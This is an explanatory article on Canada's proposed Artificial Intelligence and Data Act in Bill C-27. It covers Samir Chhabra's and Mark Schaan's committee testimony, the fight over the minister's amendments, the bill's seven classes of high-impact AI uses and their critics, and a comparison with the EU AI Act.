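# Samir Chhabra's testimony on high-impact systems in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

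## The bill, the committee and the minister's letters

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a Canadian federal proposal to regulate artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. For much of that time, the bill was before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), where officials from the Department of Industry, including Samir Chhabra, a director general, explained it. Their job was awkward because Champagne announced large changes to AIDA in September 2023, but the committee did not receive the legal wording until the end of November.

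### One bill and three laws

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, contained three statutes. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced business privacy rules that were more than twenty years old. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose fines on the Commissioner's recommendation. Part 3, AIDA, was a separate regime with its own duties. When a committee member spoke of three bills, Chhabra's superior Mark Schaan corrected her: "It's one bill and three laws." The exchange is in the parliamentary transcript republished on openparliament.ca. Because the bill combined these statutes, the committee chose to hear witnesses on privacy first and on AIDA afterwards.

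When Champagne opened the committee's study on 26 September 2023, he said he wanted AIDA to cover systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job, but not software that checks grammar or suggests a film (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 086*, 2023). In a press release about a voluntary AI code, *Le ministre Champagne présente un code de conduite volontaire*, the Government of Canada said more generally that the bill would focus on the systems with the greatest effect on health, safety and human rights. These were the "high-impact systems" to which most of AIDA's requirements applied.

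The June 2022 version of the bill placed the main duties on the "person responsible" for a high-impact system, a term covering anyone who designed, developed, made available or managed it. Walsh explains in a note for the law firm Gowling WLG that section 7 required this person to assess whether the system was high-impact. If it was, the person had to identify and reduce its risks of harm and biased output.

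The bill defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss that an individual suffers. It defined biased output as content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction from an AI system that disadvantages a person, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex or disability. Both definitions concern effects on individuals, so damage spread thinly across a whole society, such as damage to the quality of public debate, does not fit easily under either.

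The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" entirely to regulations, which are rules that cabinet makes under a statute once Parliament has passed it, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Bill C-27 federal government releases amendments to Canada's proposed AI law* (2023). A company reading the bill in 2022 could therefore learn roughly what the owner of a high-impact system would have to do, but not whether its own system was high-impact. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that regulations would also settle what counts as a justification for an otherwise discriminatory AI decision, and so part of what counts as biased output (*Evidence Number 087*, 2023).

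Champagne defended this design as flexible. His model was the existing privacy statute, which rested on broad principles and had lasted through two decades of new technology, and he thought a more prescriptive law might be obsolete within five years. The signatories of a collective letter of 25 September 2023, which the civil-liberties group BCCLA (2023) published, argued that leaving most of the details to later regulations added no flexibility and weakened democratic accountability. Champagne cited ChatGPT as proof that only a framework could keep pace, while Sébastien Lemire, the Bloc Québécois member, cited it as a reason to think the bill was already out of date. Lemire's view had some support in the changes Champagne announced, which included new duties in the act for general-purpose systems like ChatGPT.

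### Who could speak for the changes

Chhabra ran the Marketplace Framework Policy Branch. He reported to Schaan, the senior assistant deputy minister for the Strategy and Innovation Policy Sector. The deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, ranked above Schaan and below Champagne, the minister. By convention, officials before a committee explain a policy's purpose and how a text works, while the minister answers for the choice of policy and decides what to release. Chhabra accompanied Champagne and Schaan to the committee on 26 September but did not speak.

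Officials could describe what the government intended but could not commit it to specific wording. At the end of that meeting, Lemire wanted the government's amendments in hand before he questioned the officials again, and the chair, Joël Lightbound, replied that he did not think it was their prerogative to table the amendments. Three weeks later Rick Perkins, the Conservative industry critic, asked Schaan which words in the privacy act's purpose clause would change. Schaan said where the word "fundamental" would probably go, but prefaced the answer with "Subject to the ultimate drafting decisions of the drafters".

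Members formally move amendments in committee, even those that come from a minister. According to the House of Commons guide to its services for members, they can first do so at clause-by-clause study, when a committee debates and votes on each clause. Francis Drouin, a Liberal, relied on this rule when the dispute began. Masse answered that departments draft such amendments and that the member who moves a minister's amendment does so "in name only". Both were right. Under the rule, the government was not ordinarily obliged to show its wording in September, but that does not explain why a minister would announce the changes without it.

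### Eight changes and an order to produce them

Three of the eight changes that Champagne announced on 26 September concerned privacy: recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, stronger protection for children, and more room for the Privacy Commissioner to settle cases by agreement. The other five concerned AIDA. Champagne said the government would

- define classes of systems that would typically count as high-impact;
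- create distinct obligations for general-purpose systems;
- separate the duties of those who develop AI systems from the duties of those who manage and deploy them;
- strengthen and clarify the role of the AI and Data Commissioner, the official who would help administer the act;
- bring key definitions into line with the European Union's AI Act and with other advanced economies.

"These are the amendments that we are proposing to the bill," Champagne said. Perkins asked him to table them that day. Brian Masse, the New Democrat, interrupted another member's questions to ask whether members were discussing drafted amendments or ideas, and Champagne replied that the legal text would come at clause-by-clause study. He presented the early notice as a way to save members from spending half an hour arguing for something the government had already accepted. Later in the meeting, speaking French,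 he mentioned a draft of the amendments "that I already have", which made it less clear whether the text had been written.

Two days later, Dufresne came to testify. After he read his opening statement, Brad Vis, a Conservative, moved that the committee order the minister to hand over the amendments. The argument lasted more than an hour, and the committee let Dufresne go without asking him a question. The committee rejected Perkins's proposal to halt the study until the text arrived. Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, proposed that the documents come "when they are available", but the opposition won a vote, six to five, to replace those words with a deadline of five business days. The committee then adopted the order and a request that the minister return.

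Turnbull said that no hidden text existed. "They're not cooked up in the backroom," he said of the amendments, and he attributed the dispute to a misreading of a minister who had shown he was open to change. Lemire read Turnbull the minister's remark about a draft. Champagne's later letters fit Turnbull's account better, since he described drafting as still under way in October, but they come from the same government whose candour was in question. Champagne may have had an outline on 26 September and called it a draft.

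### The letter of 3 October

The reply met the deadline but did not contain what the committee had ordered. In the letter, dated 3 October, Champagne (2023) wrote that the government was ready to work with members to develop amendments to AIDA, and listed the areas, which an annex described. IT World Canada reported that, under the annex, developers of general-purpose systems would have to take measures against biased output before release. Hemmadi (2023) reported on the news site The Logic that the rules for high-impact systems would cover health care, policing, the courts, employment, content moderation and search.

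The letter gave a fairly exact test for what made a system high-impact. Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments* quotes the test, under which a system would qualify if any of the uses its makers intended "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" one of the classes to be listed in a schedule to the act. The amendments would let cabinet change the list by regulation and would remove the section 7 duty to assess one's own system. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, called the list vague and open-ended, and objected that the government still had not said how much risk would make a system high-impact.

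### The argument of 17 October

When the officials, including Chhabra and Schaan, returned on 17 October, members spent well over an hour on the letter before putting most of the session's questions to them. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 089* (2023) records the dispute in full. Perkins compared the minister's testimony with the letter line by line. In September, Champagne had said of the AI and Data Commissioner's role that "we will strengthen and clarify" it. In October, he wrote that the government "would support amendments" to do so, which suggested that someone else might write them. Perkins accused him of giving two different accounts.

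His larger complaint was that the witnesses due to appear at more than a dozen upcoming meetings had prepared their comments on the bill as printed. He summed up the calls he was getting as "What am I supposed to comment on in this bill?" He argued that a lawyer or a company could not judge the changes from a general description, because courts would interpret the words of the statute. Masse raised the same problem for groups with less money, which pay lawyers to draft submissions and could now be paying for work on clauses that the government meant to replace.

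Turnbull answered that the minister had come "in good faith", that all members had received the information at the same time, and that the letter was more detailed than the "legalese of actual amendments" would have been. His answer has some merit, because most witnesses can discuss a plain description of a policy more easily than a string of replacement lines, and without the letter the committee would have started its hearings knowing less. Perkins also overstated his case when he complained that the letter named no section to be amended on the split between developers and managers. A few minutes later he read out the letter's statement that new sections would replace sections 8 and 9 of AIDA.

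A summary cannot show exactly what a duty covers. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the committee on 23 November that companies found it hard to comment without the actual wording. The Chamber was not part of the dispute between the political parties, and the government was trying to reassure it.

The members voted eleven to none for a compromise that Masse put together, ordering the text of the three privacy amendments by 20 October and leaving AIDA for later. Perkins had already offered the government about six weeks for the AIDA wording, provided it arrived before the AIDA hearings. On 20 October Champagne (2023) sent the privacy drafts and warned that the Department of Justice had not finished its legal and linguistic review.

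### The text of 28 November

The AIDA wording came with a letter filed on 28 November, six weeks after that meeting. Champagne (2023) attached the full motions and a guide to the reasons for them. The five areas were unchanged from 3 October, and the test for a high-impact system had barely changed. A system qualified if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within" a class of uses in the schedule. Comments on the test based on the October letter therefore still largely applied. So did Sookman's objection, because the regime still covered systems according to their kind of use rather than a measured level of risk.

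The two letters differ much more on other points. In October Champagne had offered to support clarification of the Commissioner's role; the November motions transferred the minister's investigative powers to that office and added powers to enter premises and test AI systems. The largest motion replaced the core of AIDA, from page 88 to page 90 of the bill, with new sections. The motions also dropped the term "person responsible", to which the 2022 duties were attached, and set separate obligations for each role. A witness who had prepared a close reading of the old sections would have been analysing text that the government intended to delete, as Perkins and Masse had feared.

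Champagne nearly conceded the point when he wrote that the amendments were "substantial and interlinked" and that members needed to review them as a whole to see how they would work together. Members could not have done that with the October letter. He also repeated an offer to send officials back to explain the technical side.

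## What Chhabra told the committee, and how its study ended

Chhabra's answers to the committee mostly concerned the privacy act, and he said little about AIDA. On 17 October 2023, when a member asked about penalties under both laws, he gave only the privacy act's figures. On 8 April 2024, he said that AIDA would become a separate law, with a schedule that would not affect the privacy act's. He did not explain in either answer what made a system high-impact, what the person responsible for one would have to do, or what the regulations would contain.

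This is largely because the committee left AIDA until last, both when hearing witnesses and when voting on amendments. As the senior official, Schaan also took most of the questions, so he made most of the department's statements about AIDA on those two days.

### Half an hour of questions

On 17 October 2023 the argument over the minister's missing amendments lasted until half past five, and the meeting had to end at six. Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, had one of the last turns and asked about the penalties for breaking AIDA and the CPPA. Schaan said he would start with the CPPA, then AIDA. He described the Privacy Commissioner's power to order a company to change its practices, outlined how the fines worked, and asked Chhabra for the numbers.

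Chhabra described the bill as it was tabled, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. The Commissioner could recommend an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. For the most serious offences, the maximum rose to $25 million or 5%, again whichever was higher. His examples were disobeying an order, obstructing an investigation, retaliating against a whistle-blower and failing to tell the Commissioner about a privacy breach.

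Van Bynen then asked what would stop a very large company from treating such fines as a cost of doing business. Schaan replied that 3% of revenue, not profit, would matter even to the largest firms, and that a company that kept breaking the law could lose the right to use personal information at all. Chhabra added that the penalties would be the highest in the world. That was not true of the 3% figure, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The chair gave the last minute to Lemire, who asked about children's data, and nobody returned to AIDA's penalties.

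Schaan had said more about AIDA earlier in the half hour, when Lemire asked whether artists and writers could count on fair payment in the age of AI. Schaan said that this was a matter for the Copyright Act, on which the government had opened a separate consultation. He called AIDA "a law of general application", meaning that it would apply across the economy. It would address "all uses of AI systems that have significant societal or economic impacts", he said, and these might include parts of the creative sector.

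Schaan's description was broader than the text. Champagne's October letter defined high-impact systems by a list of uses, so a large effect on musicians would not have been enough to make a system high-impact. Schaan also said that the law took account of the ways AI could harm society overall, although the bill's definition of harm covered only individuals. He was answering a question about copyright and may have meant only to give AIDA's general purpose, but his answer would have given a listener an exaggerated idea of its reach.

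Masse asked about the voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, which Champagne had announced on 27 September. Masse, who had worked on a right-to-repair bill, pointed out that some companies had never joined the voluntary agreement in that field. Schaan traced the code to the G7, whose leaders had asked their digital ministers that spring to work on principles for generative AI and possibly a code. The United States had since obtained commitments from its largest developers. Canada held round tables with its own companies because generative AI could already cause harm and AIDA's regulations were still to come. Schaan said the signatories included two Canadian AI companies, Cohere and Coveo.

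Masse also asked how much of the code would end up in the regulations. "The code is not regulation and the code will not be regulation," Schaan said. He called it "a bridge between now and when regulation will be in place". The code used the same general headings as the department's companion document, a paper explaining AIDA. He argued that a company that began assessing its risks under the code would therefore be well prepared for the law. This was a reasonable argument for signing the code if Parliament passed the law.

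### Fifty minutes on a number

Clause-by-clause study began on 8 April 2024, with Schaan, Chhabra and Runa Angus, a senior director in the same department, present. Members voted down a Conservative proposal to hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity, then turned to the first amendment, a government proposal to add the numeral "1" to a reference to the privacy act's schedule. The schedule listed only the World Anti-Doping Agency, which came under the existing privacy statute and would have come under the new one.

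Perkins asked why the schedule needed a number. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 116* (2024) records Chhabra's reply that the Department of Justice had recommended it for precision. Perkins suspected that the reason was the government's plan to amend AIDA by adding a list of high-impact uses as Schedule 2. Angus told him there was no connection. Perkins said he still did not understand, and Chhabra answered that, if the bill passed, "AIDA would become its own stand-alone piece of legislation", as would the CPPA, and the two schedules "would not interact with one another".

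The bill as tabled would also have made AIDA a separate law, but it gave AIDA no schedule, so Chhabra's remark about two schedules assumed the amendments. He was right that a list of organisations in one law could not affect a list of AI uses in the other, though the schedules' numbers were linked, as Perkins said. Schaan eventually said "There is a relationship in the numbering" and added that the government would probably leave both schedules unnumbered if the amendment failed.

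Masse asked to see the drafting convention the officials kept citing. Schaan did not have it, and Masse complained that the Department of Industry was speaking for a department that was not present. When Vis asked which department had written AIDA's schedule, Schaan said the two departments had worked together on the government's amendments.

Perkins used the numbering to raise one item on AIDA's list, the use of AI to moderate or rank online content. He argued that it would let the government influence what Canadians see on social media, and asked whether any country except China had taken such a power. Schaan replied that the schedule listed the types of high-impact system that would be regulated, including those that influence behaviour through online recommendations. He added that such systems were receiving a good deal of attention internationally. He did not say what the regulation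 would require of a social media company, although Perkins's accusation depended on that. Turnbull objected that none of this concerned the amendment, and Lightbound agreed.

Lightbound had a twenty-page list of amendments, and the vote on AIDA's schedule was on page 20. He told Perkins the committee would get there, then corrected himself: "I'm not so sure we will get there".

Later in the debate, Vis asked about a provision for changing the privacy act's schedule. Chhabra, again describing the bill as tabled, explained that cabinet could add organisations to the schedule or remove them. Nobody asked him about cabinet's similar power over AIDA's list of uses.

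The committee approved the numeral by six votes to five after about fifty minutes of debate. Jennifer O'Connell, a Liberal, had called the debate embarrassing and wondered whether it was a filibuster. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, answered that members had a right to ask why the government was changing its own bill. Lightbound congratulated everyone on finishing the first of 156 amendments to clause 2. That clause contained the entire privacy act, so the committee could not vote on AIDA until it had dealt with the other 155.

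The committee spent the remaining time on a preamble that Vis wanted to add to the privacy act (CPPA). One line said that AI systems should uphold Canadian norms and values. Schaan advised against that line because the act was supposed to apply to every technology alike, and a reference to AI could confuse the courts. He noted that members had also proposed a preamble for AIDA, and that preamble would guide how courts read AIDA.

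### Stuck on clause 2

The three officials returned two days later (openparliament.ca), and the committee resumed with the same preamble. On 15 April, members removed some wording about "accepted practices" from the bill, according to The Wire Report's *INDU committee takes out "accepted practices" language from C-27* (2024).

AI came up again indirectly at about this time. A motion recorded by openparliament.ca (2024) requested the speaking notes the deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, had used at a business breakfast. According to the motion, Kennedy had discussed using Bill C-27 to fight online misinformation by moderating the social media content Canadians see. Perkins had already cited the speech on 8 April as evidence of the government's intentions. A deputy minister's remarks are fair evidence of a department's aims, but they don't determine what powers a law would give.

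By 1 May the members were defining "sensitive" information, according to the minutes in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting*. The definition mattered to businesses because the privacy act required more care with sensitive data. The members did not settle on a definition until 22 May. By then Perkins and Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois had agreed on a list of examples introduced by "may include", and Perkins said the current and past privacy commissioners were comfortable with the result.

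Masse asked the officials to explain the change for the public, and Chhabra answered in Schaan's absence. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he described the privacy act as the members were about to amend it. The list would guide the Privacy Commissioner, who could still treat other information as sensitive if the context called for it. The word "may" also allowed for listed information not to be sensitive. Citing *RBC v. Trang*, a Supreme Court case about a bank's disclosure of mortgage information, Chhabra said that a court might in rare cases decide this even about financial data. Masse said this dealt with the worry about "consent fatigue", in which people receive so many requests for consent that they stop paying attention.

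Officials could give this kind of help during clause-by-clause study, when members had a text in front of them and wanted to know the effect of a single word. AIDA's definitions would have needed the same kind of explanation. The exchange also suggests that the opposition wanted more than delay, since three parties had used a week away from Ottawa to find wording they could all accept.

The study stalled on the next disputed amendment, CPC-9. The disagreement was probably about the proposed privacy tribunal, since openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #125 for Industry, Science and Technology* gives "tribunal" as the meeting's "winning word". Before the members took up CPC-9 on 27 May, they argued about whether to summon witnesses on Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded clean-technology foundation whose spending the Auditor General had criticised. Turnbull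 thought a summons premature. Masse disliked summonses but voted for this one because he expected the matter to keep coming back until the committee dealt with it. The summons passed six to five.

Chhabra and Angus returned on 19 September, after the summer break, when the committee was still on CPC-9 (openparliament.ca has the chair's welcome). A week later, Lightbound half-apologized to the two officials, saying "They haven't been asked a lot at the last few meetings." He had little hope that anyone would question them that day either. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that Perkins immediately revived a motion for the funding agreements between the department and SDTC, which members had been debating when they adjourned on the Monday. The motion passed, again by six to five, and the committee returned to CPC-9.

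The Conservatives brought most of the motions that interrupted the bill, and the Liberals blamed them for the delay. But the opposition had a majority on the committee, and the SDTC motions needed votes from other parties to pass. The government also made the work longer with its own amendments. Perkins counted 55 of them, and Masse remarked that the bill was much smaller than the pile of amendments meant to fix it. Above all, putting three laws into one bill meant that a disagreement about privacy could hold up AIDA indefinitely.

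### The lapse and what followed

The committee met sixteen more times between the start of October and 12 December, going by the dates in openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024*, but it never reached AIDA. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who had announced that he would resign. Prorogation ends a session and every government bill that has not become law. The House can agree to revive such bills in its next session, but an election in April 2025 removed that possibility. Any successor to AIDA would have to start as a new bill, so the voluntary code that Schaan had called a bridge no longer had a regulation due to follow it.

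In May 2025, Mark Carney, who had succeeded Trudeau, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The following month, Solomon said the government would focus less on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. This was a clear change from Champagne, who had presented AIDA as urgent.

At a later committee hearing, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, welcomed the appointment of an AI minister but thought the government had not consulted enough on the AI strategy it was preparing. The witness Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, mentioned the new Canadian AI Safety Institute and the minister's talks with industry. According to the exchange published by openparliament.ca, he called these "baby steps in the right direction" and said that most of the work lay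 ahead. AIDA would have put legal duties on companies, which an institute that studies risks and a strategy that sets priorities do not.

Parliament continued to question the government about AI in 2026. On 2 February, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research met to discuss the mandates of Solomon and the industry minister, according to its *Evidence, Number 022* (2026). On 15 June, Solomon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, where Bill C-27 had stalled. The committee's *Evidence, Number 045* (2026) records that its new chair, Ben Carr, introduced the subject as artificial intelligence in Canada "and a variety of things in relation to that file".

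## Which uses of AI counted as high-impact

The guide that Champagne sent with the November 2023 motions is the fullest official explanation of what made a system high-impact, because the committee never reached AIDA. The schedule in those motions listed seven classes of uses: employment, services, biometrics, online content, health care and emergencies, courts, and policing.

### How the test worked

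A company would have had to answer four questions about its product.

1. Was it an AI system? The motions defined one as technology that uses a model to make inferences and so generates output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules a programmer has written out would usually fall outside.
2. Was it part of trade across a provincial or national border? AIDA applied only to systems that companies made available or used in such trade, because the provinces regulate most business within their own borders. A system still in development was outside too.
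3. What were its intended uses? One listed use was enough, however many harmless ones the system also had.
4. Could someone reasonably conclude that any of those uses fell within a class in the schedule?

None of these questions concerned how likely or how serious the harm was.

The word "reasonably" would have made it hard for a company to avoid the high-impact category by declaring a narrow purpose while advertising a wider one. However, the definition didn't specify whose intention counted. The natural reading is that the maker's did, but an employer who sets up an ordinary chatbot to sort CVs also intends a use for it, and the motions left that case unclear.

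Companies would have classified their own systems first. Section 14 let the AI and Data Commissioner order a company to hand over its assessment of whether a system was high-impact and, if so, in which class. The Commissioner then had to say in writing whether he or she agreed, and why. So a prudent company would still have made an assessment, even though the government had dropped the 2022 duty to do so.

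### The seven classes

The first two classes came from anti-discrimination law. Class 1 covered AI used in matters relating to employment decisions, including recruitment, pay, promotion, training and dismissal. According to Champagne's guide, this class was included because AI systems trained on historical data can repeat old biases when they determine who sees a job advertisement or how applicants rank.

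Class 2 covered decisions about whether to provide a service to an individual, the type and cost of the service, and whom to serve first. The guide's example of past discrimination was redlining, in which a business withholds services from people because of their neighbourhood. An AI system that helps a bank decide on mortgages would fall into this class. The motions did not define "services".

Class 3 covered systems that use biometric information, meaning data about the body such as a face or a voice, to identify someone or to assess a person's behaviour or state of mind. According to the guide, people mostly cannot change their biometric data, such systems have shown racial and gender bias, and poorly tested inferences about someone's mind can do psychological harm. The class excluded systems that confirm a person's identity with that person's consent, as when a customer opens a banking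 app with her face, but it included systems that assess behaviour or state of mind even when the person consents.

Class 4 covered AI used to moderate or rank content on online communications platforms, including search engines and social media services. The government listed it more for its cumulative effect on society than for its effect on any one person. According to the guide, moderation systems can misread minority dialects, or treat people who describe violence they have suffered like those who commit it. Ranking systems can also develop feedback loops that harm children.

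Class 5 covered health care and emergency services. The guide mentioned systems that sort patients in an emergency ward and systems that give health advice directly to the public online. The class excluded medical devices for humans because Health Canada already assesses them before sale and monitors them afterwards. Software that reads a scan for signs of cancer would therefore generally fall outside AIDA as a medical device, even though much less dangerous hospital software was covered.

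Class 6 was the use of AI by a court or administrative body in making a determination about an individual who is a party to its proceedings. The guide's example was tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, which can perpetuate bias in past records. This class was worded more narrowly than the others. It would not cover a system that a lawyer uses to search case law, or one that a tribunal uses to decide a dispute between two companies.

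Class 7 covered AI that assists a peace officer in law enforcement. The Criminal Code defines peace officers to include prison and customs officers as well as police. Champagne's guide justified the class by citing the power these officers hold over people's lives and rights.

Classes 6 and 7 covered AI used by courts and police, even though AIDA did not regulate government, because private companies develop and run many of the systems that governments use. AIDA would have applied to a company that sold a risk-assessment tool to courts across Canada, but not to the judge who consulted it. According to the guide, federal institutions already had stricter human rights obligations under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and a Treasury Board directive governed their automated decisions. A tool that a police force built for itself and never sold would probably not have been covered, which left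 a gap in the class about police power.

### Three systems put through the test

Software sold across Canada that reads CVs and ranks job applicants would count as high-impact. It is an AI system because it uses a model to infer a score, and it falls within class 1 because its purpose is recruitment. This holds even if a manager makes the final choice, because the class covered "matters relating to determinations", and the ranking relates to the manager's decision.

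A hospital appointment scheduler is harder to classify. If it only sends reminders on fixed dates, it is probably not an AI system. If it predicts which patients will miss their appointments and fills their slots, it is an AI system whose use relates to health care. The exclusion for medical devices doesn't apply, since arranging a visit neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. On a plain reading, the scheduler is high-impact under class 5, and if it also decides who gets the earliest slot, it falls within class 2 as well. Those decisions can matter to patients, because a system that predicts that poorer patients will miss visits could lead a hospital to double-book them.

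A grammar checker for general use fits none of the classes, which agrees with what Champagne told the committee in September 2023. The same technology could be high-impact, though, if a company built it into a product for a listed use. On 7 February 2024, Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services asked the committee whether AI would still be high-impact if it were only the autocorrect an officer uses when filling out a traffic ticket (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). Ordinary autocorrect would not be, because its maker does not intend it for policing. But a ticketing app made for police, with autocorrect built in, assists an officer in law enforcement, and class 7 made no exception for it.

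### Changing the list

Section 36.1 gave cabinet the power to add, change or remove a class or subclass by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Cabinet first had to take four things into account:

- the risk that the uses would have adverse effects on the economy, on society or on individuals, including their health, safety and internationally recognised human rights;
- how severe and widespread those effects were;
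- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might suffer them;
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the uses adequately.

These factors partly addressed Sookman's objection in October 2023 that the government had offered no criteria for adding systems to the list. Under the November text, cabinet had to consider the factors but did not have to find that a use exceeded any particular level of risk. The factors also did not apply to the seven original classes, which Parliament would have enacted directly.

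Champagne compared the schedule to those in federal laws on hazardous products and dangerous goods, which the government can also update by regulation. The mechanism is similar, but cabinet would have had more room for judgment with the AI schedule, because "the prioritization of services" lacks the measurable properties of a chemical.

The fourth factor was meant to prevent duplication. Fasken doubted it would restrain cabinet much, because the government had admitted that other laws already covered the first seven classes to some degree. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) also wanted cabinet to consider effects on trade and innovation. The first factor mentioned the economy, but it covered only harm from the use of AI, and the Chamber was worried about harm from the regulation.

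Some critics thought the list was too short. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness in the next Parliament said the classes mainly covered uses that affect people directly, such as hiring, even though AI in factories and other industrial settings can also be seriously dangerous. The witness acknowledged that cabinet could have added industrial uses later.

### Objections to the breadth of the classes

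Most of the criticism was that the list was too broad. One witness, quoted by openparliament.ca, said that health care includes uses with very different effects, from a scheduling application to diagnosis and treatment. The witness argued that under negligence law, what matters is how much damage someone could do in a given situation, so not everything in medicine counts as dangerous. Foster made a similar point about employment. An employer interviewing a candidate by video uses AI to detect a face and perhaps blur the background, and she did not think this was high-risk.

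Amanda Craig of Microsoft told the committee that a restaurant chain's inventory management system would face the same requirements as facial recognition, but none of the seven classes covers inventory. She later explained that by low-risk systems she had meant what the bill called general-purpose systems, for which it set separate duties. A tool built only to track a restaurant's stock would not be a general-purpose system either.

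Champagne's guide had already addressed the objection. It said that risk would vary within a class and that the obligations were "intended to scale in proportion to the risks they present", so a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". Section 37.1 also allowed regulations to distinguish among categories of AI systems, so the government could have written lighter rules for appointment scheduling than for emergency triage.

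This is a decent answer to the charge that AIDA would treat every system in a class alike, but it is less reassuring for a company deciding what to build. Section 37.1 said that regulations "may" distinguish between systems, but those regulations did not exist, and the guide had no legal force, as the Canadian Chamber of Commerce observed. Even the maker of a harmless scheduler would have had to assess its possible effects to show that they were small. Foster said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, presumably meaning the most demanding kind, but small companies would still have had to find out which kind applied to them.

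The Canadian Bankers Association's *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024) proposed a change that kept the government's design. It noted that the motions did not define "categories", and recommended that the act itself set risk thresholds within classes and subclasses. Representatives of Google and Meta wanted the definition of harm to cover only material harm. This would have reduced what companies had to do about small risks, but would not by itself have taken any system off the list, because the test for a high-impact system did not refer to harm.

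Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked the companies whether it wasn't normal for elected legislators to define "high impact" differently from the industry they were regulating. Foster agreed that it was "perfectly legitimate". One industry proposal, from the Chamber, was to limit class 1 to AI decisions that no human reviews. The tool that ranks job applicants would then fall outside the class whenever a manager looked at the ranking, even if the manager never read past the first ten names.

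The objection to "services" was stronger. Sookman contrasted class 2 with the draft European law, which referred to essential services, and said the Canadian wording could cover any kind of service, including many that the provinces already regulated. The Chamber gave home maintenance and entertainment as examples. Under a literal reading, a system that decides which customer a plumber visits first is high-impact. The government could have fixed this with a subclass or the word "essential", and it did not explain in its guide why it left that word out.

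The Chamber overcorrected by proposing to limit class 2 to government services. This would have excluded private lending and insurance, which the Chamber listed in the same submission among the consequential uses a law should cover.

On biometrics, the Chamber argued that a smartwatch that follows hand movements might qualify, because almost any information about a person relates to "behaviour or state of mind". It quoted the class with an ellipsis where the November text has the words "the assessment of". Those words, which were not in the October version, weaken the example, because a watch that registers a hand gesture as a command is not obviously assessing anyone's behaviour.

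Class 4 drew the most political criticism. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, said it meant the department "could monitor what was happening on social media". The witnesses he questioned were less concerned, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Tessari L'Allié thought the class might go too far but was neither for nor against it, since cabinet could adjust the schedule later. Todd Bailey, a lawyer with the AI investment organisation Scale AI, thought it made sense to call the AI that shapes social media high-impact.

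Rachel Curran of Meta said she would welcome rules about content, but wanted Parliament to debate them openly in a bill on online harms. She did not deny that Meta's systems choose what people see, but said that putting such rules in an AI law looked like content regulation "through the back door". Sookman had also thought it wrong to leave such a sensitive subject to a minister. The government introduced an online harms bill later that month, but it lapsed along with Bill C-27.

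The charge of monitoring was exaggerated. Class 4 covered the platforms' own software, and listing it would have required companies to manage its risks of harm and biased output. The class did not let officials read private messages or order a company to delete a post. But the motions would also have required companies to take any other measures prescribed by regulation, and they did not rule out measures affecting what a platform shows. People who distrusted the government had some reason to want the act to rule those out.

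The boundaries of the class were also vague. Curran worried that it might cover a Canadian retailer that uses AI to rank camping gear, and the Chamber worried that it might cover a company's internal messaging tools. The guide referred to "large" platforms, but the schedule did not include that word, and the motions did not define "online communications platform". The November text covered AI used in "matters relating to" moderation, but the version Perkins read aloud in April 2024 covered AI used in "moderating content", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. If Perkins was reading accurately, the government had narrowed the class a little.

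### The European list and its exit

The European Union's AI Act has a similar list. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use appears in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* summary gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

The Chamber called AIDA's list "materially broader" than the EU's, which was true for services and online content. The EU deals with the largest social media platforms and search engines under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. But the EU was stricter in other areas. It lists education and critical infrastructure, which had no separate class under AIDA, and it bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Under AIDA, a company could have sold an emotion-recognition tool to employers if it met the duties for a high-impact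 system.

The largest difference is that the European law has an exit for individual systems. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the four situations in which a system can qualify:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
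- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

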